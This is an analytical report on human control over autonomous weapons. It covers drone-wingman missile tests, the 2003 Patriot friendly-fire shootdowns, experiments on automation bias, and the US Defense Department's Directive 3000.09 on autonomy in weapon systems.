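The MQ-28 shot is the best documented of the four. The drone fired a live AIM-120, an American radar-guided missile, over the Woomera range in South Australia. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) says the team went from idea to execution in nine months. A person authorised the shot, so when Boeing calls the test an "autonomous" weapon engagement, it cannot mean that the drone decided to attack. The test showed that an approval could reach the drone and produce a hit. Everyone on the range already knew what the target was, so the operator did not have to work out whether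 an unknown aircraft was hostile.

The Kızılelma, made by the Turkish company Baykar, had fired first, hitting its target off Sinop on the Black Sea coast with a Turkish radar-guided missile called Gökdoğan. TWZ's *Turkey’s Fighter-Like Kizilelma Drone Shot Down Aerial Target With Radar-Guided Missile* (2025) gives the date as 28 November, while Janes gives 29 November and reports that the drone's own radar detected the target. TWZ was less sure about the radar, because five crewed F-16s took part and could have supplied the tracking data. It was also unclear whether people in the F-16s, on the ground or in both places controlled the drone, so it is not known who authorised the shot.

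European Security & Defence (2025) corrected Baykar's claim that no other drone had ever demonstrated air-to-air combat, noting that a Reaper shot down a target drone in November 2017. That Reaper used a short-range Sidewinder missile, so it is easier to defend the narrower claim that the Kızılelma was the first drone to hit an aircraft with a radar-guided missile.

Baykar (2025) describes another trial, in which the drone locked on to a crewed F-16 at 30 miles and then took a simulated shot at it. On 11 July 2026 a Kızılelma fired a supersonic missile at a target at sea from more than 120 kilometres away, according to Kabakcı (2026), in *Türkiye's Bayraktar KIZILELMA hits target in 1st live-fire test with JET-230 missile*. There seems to be no public account of who authorised that shot.

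The first American shot came from a YFQ-44A over the Mojave Desert in California. The Air Force announced it on 15 July 2026, but the code on a launch photograph in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft* suggests it took place on 10 July. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, told Breaking Defense that the missile "was tracking the target". The target existed only as data, however, and a spokesperson said the AIM-120 was inert (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*). "Inert" presumably means that the missile had a working motor but no explosive warhead.

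Accounts of that test differ on how much the drone did. New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* (2026) reports that the onboard software sought out the target and a supervisor on the ground gave the order to fire. An Anduril vice-president told Breaking Defense that the software "ingested a target track", an operator told the aircraft to engage, and the aircraft fired. His account suggests that the track came from another source, and it is the better evidence because Anduril took part in the test. In both accounts, a person ordered an attack on a specific target.

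The YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 at a digital target over the same desert, Stassis (2026) reported in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition from internal weapons*. The aircraft carried the missile in an internal bay, which helps keep it hard to detect on radar. Earlier flights had checked that the aircraft carried out operators' commands precisely, according to an Air Force statement quoted by Rogoway (2026) in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile And Did It From Its Weapons*. Neither account identifies who authorised the shot.

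### Production at the end of 2026

The US Air Force ordered both of its types of Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) into production in June 2026, before either had fired a missile. It has not disclosed how many it ordered or at what price. At the time, it expected to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade. By September, it wanted at least 500 CCAs by 2032 and 500 new drones to succeed the Reaper, according to Trevithick (2026) in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032 Now In*. The long-term goal is about 1,000 CCAs.

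Testing continues alongside production. A YFQ-42A crashed in the California desert in the spring, and the type resumed flying in May after about a month on the ground. In September the Air Force received a Vengeance at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada for further tests. Crewed fighters had flown beside both American types that summer, but their pilots did not control the drones, according to the Czech report *Anduril a F-22 Raptor* (Volný.cz, 2026). The Air Force was also testing portable ground control stations, so fighter pilots may not be the only people directing these aircraft.

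Australia ordered six operational MQ-28s and an improved prototype the day after its missile test, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Funding boost for Australian-made Ghost Bat* (2025). TWZ found no clear date for the aircraft to be ready for combat. Kadidal (2026) reports in *Australia explores European weapons integration for Ghost Bat* that the government was considering British weapons for it in February 2026.

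Turkey appears to be ahead in deliveries. Daily Sabah's *Türkiye becomes 1st to add unmanned fighter jet to military inventory* (2026) reports Baykar's announcement that three Kızılelmas have entered service, though the company did not say when it delivered them or to which branch. Indonesia has ordered 12, with deliveries from 2028.

### What the US Air Force promises

The Air Force made its fullest promise of human control when it announced the July live-fire test. *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (U.S. Air Force, 2026) states that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons", that only a human operator can decide to release one, and that the operator will keep command and control of the aircraft "at all times". Officials had given a similar assurance in February, when the drones began carrying inert missiles, according to SOFX (2026), a defence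 news site.

In the same announcement, General Dale White, who oversees major weapons programmes for the Pentagon, said the drones could run through the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The announcement does not define those parameters. His statement is compatible with the promise if the pilot chooses the target and the software only carries out the launch, but less clearly so if the parameters describe a type of target and an area.

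Press descriptions add to the confusion. New Atlas' *Skunk Works makes history* describes a 2025 demonstration in which an F-22 pilot controlled another drone, and calls this "on the loop" because the pilot supervised without approving every action. A pilot who only supervises a drone's turns and patrols can still be in the loop for firing, with each shot needing the pilot's approval.

### A busy pilot and a jammed link

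Fighter pilots already have to fly, watch their sensors, judge threats and fire their own weapons, often alone in the cockpit. In October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to control an MQ-20 Avenger, an older drone that General Atomics uses as a stand-in for a CCA. A General Atomics executive who had flown with a tablet said that managing it while operating a jet and its weapons was really hard. A second test, in February 2026, replaced the tablet with a new pilot interface and ran autonomy software on the F-22 itself, according to SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots In US Air Force* (2026).

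Designers try to reduce the workload by letting the pilot give a few broad orders and leaving the manoeuvres to software. This helps more with flying than with approving attacks. As an illustration with invented timings, suppose a pilot can spare 20 seconds a minute to manage two drones, the ratio implied by an earlier American plan to pair 1,000 CCAs with 500 fighters. If each drone needs five seconds of routine attention a minute, the pilot has ten seconds left, but checking one request to fire might take 15. Better software could cut the routine work to two seconds per drone, which would leave time to check one request a minute but not two. A pilot who is short of time may delay a shot or approve it without a proper check. The second outcome is a case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation too readily.

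The Australian test suggests another solution, which is to have someone who isn't flying a fighter give the approval. An operator in a radar aircraft has more time and probably knows more about the surrounding airspace. But the radar aircraft usually stays well behind the fighting, so the approval signal has to travel farther.

Long-range air combat leaves some time for a decision. Two jets 30 miles (48 km) apart, flying towards each other at 300 metres per second each, meet in about 80 seconds. A 15-second check uses up nine kilometres of that gap. The delay is a real disadvantage if the enemy fires first, but it matters far less than in the last seconds before a collision, when only software can react in time.

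Jamming is harder to deal with. A CCA may fly ahead of its fighter, closer to the enemy's jammers and further from the pilot's transmitter, so noise can drown out the pilot's commands more easily. Tom's Hardware lists electronic interference and interrupted communications among the conditions the Air Force still has to test. An operator who cannot reach the drone does not command it "at all times", so the promise about weapons can hold only if the drone stops attacking when the link fails or if the operator has already approved the attack.

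### When advance authority stops being approval

Giving permission in advance deals with both problems, because the pilot can do it during a quiet moment and before the jamming starts. The wording of the order determines how much of the decision is left to the drone.

| Order | What the software decides | Has a person approved a particular attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Fire at track 12 now. | How to carry out the launch | Yes |
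| Fire at track 12 when it comes into range, within the next minute. | The moment of firing | Yes, if track 12 is still the same aircraft |
| Fire at the four aircraft in that formation. | The sequence and timing of the shots | A person has approved an attack on a particular group |
| Fire at any fighter of this type that enters this area in the next ten minutes. | Which aircraft to attack, and whether to attack at all | No |

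In the first three orders, a person chooses aircraft that someone has already detected, but in the last, the person approves a rule that the drone may apply to an aircraft nobody had seen when the pilot gave the order. Under the Pentagon's definitions, a drone that picks targets this way is operating as an autonomous weapon system. If the pilot can still cancel the order, the pilot is "on the loop" rather than "in the loop".

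Supporters of broad advance authority can argue that the pilot still exercises judgement by choosing the area, the type of target and the time limit. A pilot who knows that only enemy fighters are in a small area may make a better decision than one who has three seconds to answer a request. This argument is strongest when the area is small and the time limit is short. An airliner flying at 250 metres per second covers 15 kilometres in one minute and 150 kilometres in ten, so it may enter an area that had no civilian traffic when the pilot gave the order.

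Even an order against a single track can go wrong. If two aircraft cross close together, the tracking software may attach the approved track to the wrong one, and the drone would then carry out an attack the pilot did not approve. Having the approval expire quickly reduces this risk, as does requiring the drone to ask again if it loses the track.

Designers also have to decide whether an order stays valid when the link fails. If it lapses, an enemy can prevent the attack by jamming the link, but if it stays valid, nobody can withdraw it. When the order covers a single track for one minute, this is not very different from having a missile already in flight. When it covers a whole area for ten minutes, the drone could go on choosing targets until the time runs out.

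## The Patriot shootdowns and what human approval is worth

Requiring a person to approve each attack prevents mistakes only if that person can tell when the machine is wrong. Some of the best evidence comes from Patriot, an American air-defence missile system. Soldiers operate it from a control station near its radar and launchers, so it is not an unmanned vehicle, but its computer detects, tracks and classifies targets for them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen.

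Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it cannot fire until an operator authorises the engagement (a human in the loop), and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it (a human on the loop). Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly and radar tracks are harder to interpret. Hawley, a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air-defence systems, writes that the automatic mode gives operators few chances to influence an engagement.

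### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, two Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent and was at about 17,900 feet. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into what happened next.

A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on its radar display indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar transmissions, coming directly towards the crew. The crew interrogated the track electronically but received no reply from "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment, which answers such signals with a code. It had about one minute to decide whether to engage. The rules allowed it to fire in self-defence, and it launched a missile. The target was an aircraft, and the missile killed both men aboard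 instantly. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, three minutes passed between classification and destruction, which would include the missile's flight.

The computer classified targets by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

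The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. Ground crew had tested its encrypted mode before the engines started, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that the IFF responded to any interrogation in flight. All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the Patriot battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached its headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

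The missing IFF reply had helped the computer to classify the Tornado as a missile, and the crew then treated the same missing reply as confirmation, so their approval added little new evidence. The inquiry thought a crew with better information would probably have recognised a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. It also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

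US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), an American military news story, reports that investigators found no negligence. A person had followed the rules in approving an attack on the wrong target.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before Patriot fired. They ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so the computer could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". This arrangement failed ten days later, on 2 April.

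In Hawley's account, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The missile switched on its seeker near the predicted target, found no ballistic missile there, and hit a nearby F/A-18.

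Central Command's summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), describes a different error. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also identified the jet as a missile and concluded that the missile was aimed at the battery. Each report made the others more convincing, and the command centre ordered two launches. The summary did not explain how operators had confused an aircraft with a much faster missile.

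The two accounts disagree about whether the track was an aircraft or a phantom, and about whether anyone meant to fire. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, a reporter with another Patriot battery saw operators face spurious missile tracks. This makes Hawley's explanation plausible but does not confirm it for this shootdown. The accounts also differ on blame. Hawley says an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight, which Hawley considers unfair hindsight. A Central Command spokeswoman told the Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

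If Central Command is right, the agreement between the batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed. Two independent sensors that are each wrong once in 10,000 cases would both be wrong about the same aircraft only once in 100 million. But two Patriot batteries use the same kind of radar and similar software, so one source of interference can cause the same error in both, and an operator may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

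### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending. Patriot engaged all nine, with eight successes and one probable success. The board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1, though its own figures give about 4,600 to 1.

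As with military vehicles on a mostly civilian road, false alarms make up a larger share of all alarms when real targets are rare. Suppose Patriot's computer recognises every missile but mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. This error rate is invented. Over the war, it would produce:

41,000 ÷ 10,000 = 4.1 false alarms, beside 9 real ones

Share of alarms that are real = 9 ÷ (9 + 4.1) = 69 per cent

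The computer would correctly classify 99.99 per cent of friendly flights, but nearly a third of its alarms would still be false. The number of friendly aircraft that Patriot fires on depends on how many false alarms the crew rejects. The table assumes the crew never rejects a real alarm.

| Share of false alarms the crew catches | Friendly aircraft fired on | Share of engagements that are against friendly aircraft |
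|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 31% |
| Half | 2.1 | 19% |
| 90% | 0.4 | 4% |
| 99% | 0.04 | 0.5% |

In practice, two of Patriot's 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft, or 18 per cent. This is close to the figure in the second row, but it does not show that crews caught half the false alarms, because there seems to be no public count of the alarms they rejected.

The result also depends on what counts as a chance to make a mistake. One flight may pass several batteries, and the board thought that the 60 or so Patriot units could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft. With two million observations, an error rate of one in 10,000 would produce 200 false alarms, and only about 4 per cent of all alarms would be real. Keeping false alarms to about four would require an error rate of one in 500,000.

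An officer named Green, who had led a Patriot task force in Israel, defended the system by counting flights instead of engagements. He said in Stars and Stripes' *Army stands behind Patriot missile system as critics question its value* that two shootdowns in more than 15,800 flights meant a "99.8 percent success" rate, though his figures give 99.99 per cent. The rate shows that the risk to a pilot on any one flight was small, but an operator looking at an alarm needs to know how often such alarms are real.

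Alarms for anti-radiation missiles, the type that led to the Tornado's destruction, were probably less likely to be real than other missile alarms. All nine missiles in the board's count were ballistic, and its summary mentions no attack by an anti-radiation missile. If Iraq fired none, every alarm for one was false, however good the software was. This supports the British inquiry's view that the classification criteria should have reflected the weapons Iraq had.

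### Attention and skill

The general in charge of the Army's air-defence school asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley was pessimistic, because people find it hard to watch closely for a rare event, and long periods without a fault make them trust the machine and check it less.

When something goes wrong, a person who has been monitoring the system takes longer to notice and understand the problem than one who has been controlling it. Psychologists call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Operators also lose skills they seldom practise. Simulators help, but Hawley doubts that routine sessions prepare operators for the extreme situations in which they are most needed.

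The Army made these problems worse by reducing Patriot crews' experience and training after the system seemed successful against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Its courses emphasised rote drills. Hawley concluded that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if someone is sitting at the console.

He had warned the Army about this in an unpublished paper in 1992, so he has some interest in showing that the shootdowns were predictable. But other investigators reached similar conclusions. The British inquiry found that crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had little practice spotting false alarms. The Defense Science Board found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, and that Patriot's largely automatic procedures were designed for heavier missile attacks than Iraq made.

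### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias can lead an operator to act on a machine's wrong advice, as with the Tornado, or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to trust it.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both tendencies on 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They could identify it by the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and parts of the aircraft obscured.

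In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and made its advice right or wrong at random. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew the most. A short course that makes operators feel familiar with AI could therefore increase their automation bias, although the experiment compared different people rather than following anyone through training.

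For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time, and civilians 9.0 per cent. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and civilians about 18 per cent, after adjustment for practice scores, knowledge of AI and other differences.

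The cadets also gave more weight to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time for a well-tested adviser and 4.6 per cent for one still in testing. The civilians barely distinguished between the two.

Both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which Kahn and colleagues treat as algorithm aversion. This figure is probably inflated because it seems to include people who already had the right answer and had no reason to change it. It is based on 516 cadet rounds, almost exactly the number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44 per cent = 519). The researchers caution that they cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

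The study's results are somewhat encouraging about military training, but they do not establish that training caused the difference. The cadets had volunteered, knew more about AI and took the test three years after the civilians. They also scored 77 per cent when practising, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. Since the civilians did barely better than guessing, following advice may have made sense for many of them.

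If a Patriot crew acted on only 8 per cent of the 4.1 false alarms in the earlier example, it would make about 0.3 attacks on friendly aircraft. But Patriot crews have a harder job than the cadets had. The cadets answered before seeing any advice, and the picture contained enough information to check the advice. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw the computer's classification first, had only a radar symbol to go on, and believed a missile was coming straight at them.

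A more accurate machine can make its remaining errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

Armies now use AI aids on a much larger scale. Kahn and colleagues describe reports that US forces used the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data and helps identify targets, during the 2026 war with Iran. It gave commanders in minutes information that had previously taken hours or days. According to early reports, operators of Lavender, an Israeli system that suggested targets in Gaza, had only seconds to check each one. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. If so, training individual operators would not have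 changed the result much. There seems to be no public measurement of how often users of either system catch its errors.

### The case for a person, and the replies

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues for human judgment using a case in which his own judgment failed. In August 2009 he was leading an American Ranger platoon in the mountains of Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was approaching, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised fire on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

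Ramos thinks AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions in the reports, but he would not let it decide. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and a soldier uses context and behaviour to judge which. Ramos argues that software only compares the scene with patterns it has learned, and that more data will not change this. He told his commander immediately that the decision had been his, and a machine cannot take responsibility in this way. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in the open ocean or at high altitude, where there is less to confuse them.

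People make the same kinds of mistake even without a faulty classification from a computer. Ramos trusted several reports that agreed, much as the Patriot operators did in Central Command's account. During the same war, an American F-16 pilot learned that a radar had targeted him, assumed it was Iraqi and fired a missile at it, but the radar belonged to a Patriot battery. Human judgment was also at fault when the American warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's computer had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

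Some cases are hard to assign to either side. Before there was any official explanation for a later friendly-fire incident in Kuwait, New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* reported that most accounts blamed a Kuwaiti Patriot missile, while anonymous sources blamed a Kuwaiti fighter.

These mistakes weaken the claim that people are reliably better at identification. They do not show that a machine would judge the child by the road better, which is much harder than classifying a radar track. They also do little to weaken Ramos's argument about responsibility.

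Another objection to requiring human approval is that a missile attack may leave no time for it. Despite his criticisms, Hawley considers a high level of automation necessary when many ballistic missiles arrive together, and Pentagon policy makes an exception for some such defences. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force required its own authorisation for every Patriot shot. Hawley argues that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of action. Iraq fired no more missiles for Patriot to stop, so nobody learned how the rule would have affected the defence.

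Suppose the crew in the earlier example, facing 4.1 false alarms and nine missiles, catches half the false alarms but also rejects one real alarm in ten. It saves about two friendly aircraft and lets through 0.9 missiles on average. If the enemy fires 90 missiles and the false alarms stay the same, the crew still saves two aircraft but lets through nine missiles. The same approval step may therefore be worth having on a quiet night but let through too many missiles in a heavy attack. Whether it is worth having also depends on what the missiles would hit and whether the crew has time to answer.

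### Training, displays and time

The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to Patriot's software, displays and training. Hawley is less confident that this can work, because he thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automatic weapon reliably. His criticism is strongest when more control means only asking an operator to watch harder or press another button. The standby rule that preceded the F/A-18's loss added such a step without making sure the person taking it understood what would happen.

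The evidence favours training crews with false alarms and ambiguous cases, so that they learn when to doubt the machine. The Army has added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses and now teaches operators to question a classification. By 2017, however, it had not lengthened training much, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Hawley reports that similar errors continued in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

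A better display would give operators information they could use to challenge the computer, such as why it chose a classification, which checks had failed and whether another sensor disagreed. It should also make the firing mode obvious, because in Hawley's account the tactical director did not realise that "ready" meant "fire". Kahn and colleagues warn that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, and they cite research that favours designs that make people verify advice independently. Asking operators for their own judgment before showing the computer's answer may help for the same reason, but the aircraft experiments always used that order, so they did not test it against the alternative.

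Some of the most useful information has to come from outside the control station. The British inquiry led to recommendations for an IFF check after take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board wanted better links between air-defence systems and safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. With these measures, fewer false alarms would reach the operator, which would help even if the operator were no better at catching them.

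More time helps when it brings new evidence. A few more seconds might have saved the Tornado because its flight path was changing, but if it had been a real missile, waiting would have put the Patriot crew at risk. In a large ballistic missile attack, any delay may be unsafe. A person can still decide carefully when to switch the automatic mode on and off, and for which kinds of target.

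## The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons

Directive 3000.09 is the US military's main policy on weapons that choose their own targets. The Department of Defense issued it in November 2012 and replaced it with a revised version in January 2023. It is an internal order, not a law. It sorts weapons by who selects the target, sets standards for design and testing, and requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons. It does not prohibit any type of weapon or require a person to approve each attack.

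The 2023 version of the directive was still in force in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. A House defence bill would instruct the Pentagon to update it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

### The 2012 rule on lost communications

For semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles, the 2012 directive required engineers to plan for "degraded or lost communications", a problem that Ukrainian drone crews now face every day. If the link failed, the weapon was not to select and engage any target or group of targets that an authorised operator had not "previously selected".

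Under this rule, a drone could finish an attack on a truck that its operator had marked before the jamming began, but it could not look for another truck.

The rule was not an absolute ban. A weapon that fell outside it could still go to three senior officials for approval.

The 2023 version drops the rule. The full text, also available in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, mentions a degraded link only in the glossary, which lists "communications degradation" and jamming among the possible causes of a failure. Two other passages partly overlap with the dropped rule. One exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review only if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". The other requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the attack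 or get more input from the operator.

The 2023 text omits the 2012 rule on lost communications, but this changes little for a drone that normally asks its operator to choose a target and is designed to choose one itself when jammed. In 2012, such a drone would have broken the rule and needed senior approval. Under the 2023 text, it has an autonomous mode, so it still needs senior approval unless another exemption applies.

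The change matters more for a drone that might select a new target by mistake after losing its link. The 2012 rule required engineers to prevent that specific behaviour. The 2023 version relies on general duties to test weapons against enemy countermeasures and to minimise failures, and in its glossary "minimizing" means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels". The requirement to stop or ask for input does not replace the 2012 rule, because losing the link does not trigger it if the drone is still inside its permitted time and area.

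The deletion seems to have no public explanation. The Department of Defense's announcement, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, gives only general reasons for the revision, such as advances in technology and a requirement to update directives periodically. The drafters may have thought the definitions already covered the point. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023) describes the replacement wording as a clarification that any weapon with an autonomous mode needs review. Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 directive and now works at CNAS, a Washington research institute.

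### Human judgment without a human in the loop

Both versions of the directive require designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but neither defines "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls the term flexible because the right level can differ across weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

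The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the directive. Horowitz (2025), who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, says in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that its drafters left the phrase out on purpose. Many people, including senior defence officials, believe that the directive requires a human in the loop, which Horowitz calls a myth. A March briefing from the Congressional Research Service (2026) agrees that the standard does not mean a human in the loop. A person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously.

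Horowitz thinks the confusion comes partly from two meanings of "loop". In the broad sense, a person is always in the loop because someone always authorises the military operation, even if no one approves the particular shot. He would drop the "loop" terms and speak of human responsibility for the use of force.

Horowitz's first example is Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980. An operator normally controls it directly, but can switch it to automatic if more missiles or aircraft arrive than a person can handle. In automatic mode, nobody approves each burst. Horowitz finds human judgment in the commander's decision to use the gun and in the operator's decision to switch modes.

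Horowitz also imagines a future air-to-air missile for use where communications do not work. A commander authorises force and an operator launches the missile, which then uses image-recognition software to look for a target and cannot be called back. He argues that people have still exercised judgment, much as they do with today's radar-guided missiles.

In both examples, people judge a situation in advance and do not check the particular target. As with advance orders to a drone wingman, this works best when people can predict what the weapon will encounter. Horowitz partly agrees. He expects autonomous weapons to work best where there is little to confuse them, and thinks an autonomous tank would need much more human oversight.

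Some American commitments to human control go further than Directive 3000.09 requires. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The US Air Force has promised that only a human operator can release a weapon from a drone wingman.

### The senior review

Every semi-autonomous or autonomous weapon that the directive covers must be tested. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

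Before development, the officials check that the design allows appropriate human judgment, keeps attacks within a set time and area, and accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. They also require a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before the weapon enters service, they check that tests in realistic conditions support these findings, that operators have adequate training, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

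The review does not cover early research. Engineers can build and test prototypes of an autonomous weapon without this approval, because formal development starts only after the technology has matured. Horowitz lists the belief that this early work needs approval as another myth that slows the Pentagon down.

The 2023 version requires a weapon that has passed review to go through it again if the weapon's algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer fits. It also creates a working group to advise military services on whether a weapon needs review. Scharre explains that under the old directive it was unclear even where to ask. The Pentagon's acquisition rules must now require programmes to document any claim that a weapon is exempt.

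The exemptions and waivers changed more than the review itself.

| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised autonomous weapons defending crewed bases | Exempt for local defence against urgent or massed attacks | Still exempt, even if the weapon is somewhere else and defends the base over a network |
| Supervised autonomous weapons defending crewed vehicles and ships | Exempt if on board, for the same kinds of attack | Also exempt if the weapon defends them over a network |
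| Supervised autonomous weapons defending uncrewed vehicles and ships | Senior review | Exempt |
| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some electronic attack | Exempt | Exempt |
| Asking for a waiver in an urgent military need | Three officials together | Any one of four officials |
| Legal review under a waiver | Still required | No express exception in the waiver clause |

The deputy secretary of defense grants the waivers, which Scharre calls an "escape clause" from the approval process. The waiver covers only the senior review. Another paragraph of the 2023 version requires the military services to conduct legal reviews of these weapons, so the waiver clause's lack of an exception for legal review is less serious than it looks.

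The defence exemptions apply only to weapons that an operator can stop and that attack "materiel", the military's word for equipment. Aircraft count as materiel, apparently even with a crew on board. Patriot's automatic mode seems to fit the exemption, and in Hawley's account Patriot was in that mode when it hit the American F/A-18. Limiting targets to materiel therefore does not protect people inside an aircraft that the weapon mistakes for a missile.

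Scharre points out that the old exemptions kept people near the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 version removes that safeguard. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is also broader, with no limit to local defence against urgent or massed attacks. A supervised weapon far from any crew depends on its control link for supervision. The directive defines supervision by what the weapon's design allows and has no specific rule for when jamming cuts off the supervisor.

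### What the directive leaves out

The directive does not apply to unarmed vehicles, however autonomous, so it does not cover the Global Hawk or the Triton. It also excludes cyber weapons, unguided munitions, mines and unexploded ordnance. The CAPTOR sea mine, which released a torpedo when it detected a submarine, would probably be exempt as a mine even though it selected its own target.

The directive also excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand, and gives laser-guided and wire-guided weapons as examples. This exclusion probably covers a single-use drone that a pilot steers to impact through a fibre-optic cable, but probably not the same drone with software that takes over if the cable snaps.

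The directive also does not cover systems that are not weapons. This may exclude software that recommends targets but is not part of a weapon, even though it can influence what a person decides to attack. The directive leaves this unclear because it takes its definition of "weapon system" from a separate Pentagon dictionary.

The directive binds only the Department of Defense. Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the Stop Killer Robots coalition, notes that the directive does not cover police, border agencies or the CIA, which has used armed drones.

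### Classifying five weapons

The table applies the 2023 definitions to five kinds of weapon. The wingman has two rows because its class depends on what its software may do.

| Weapon | What a person selects | Class | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaper | An individual target | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Homing missile fired at a detected aircraft | That aircraft | Semi-autonomous | No |
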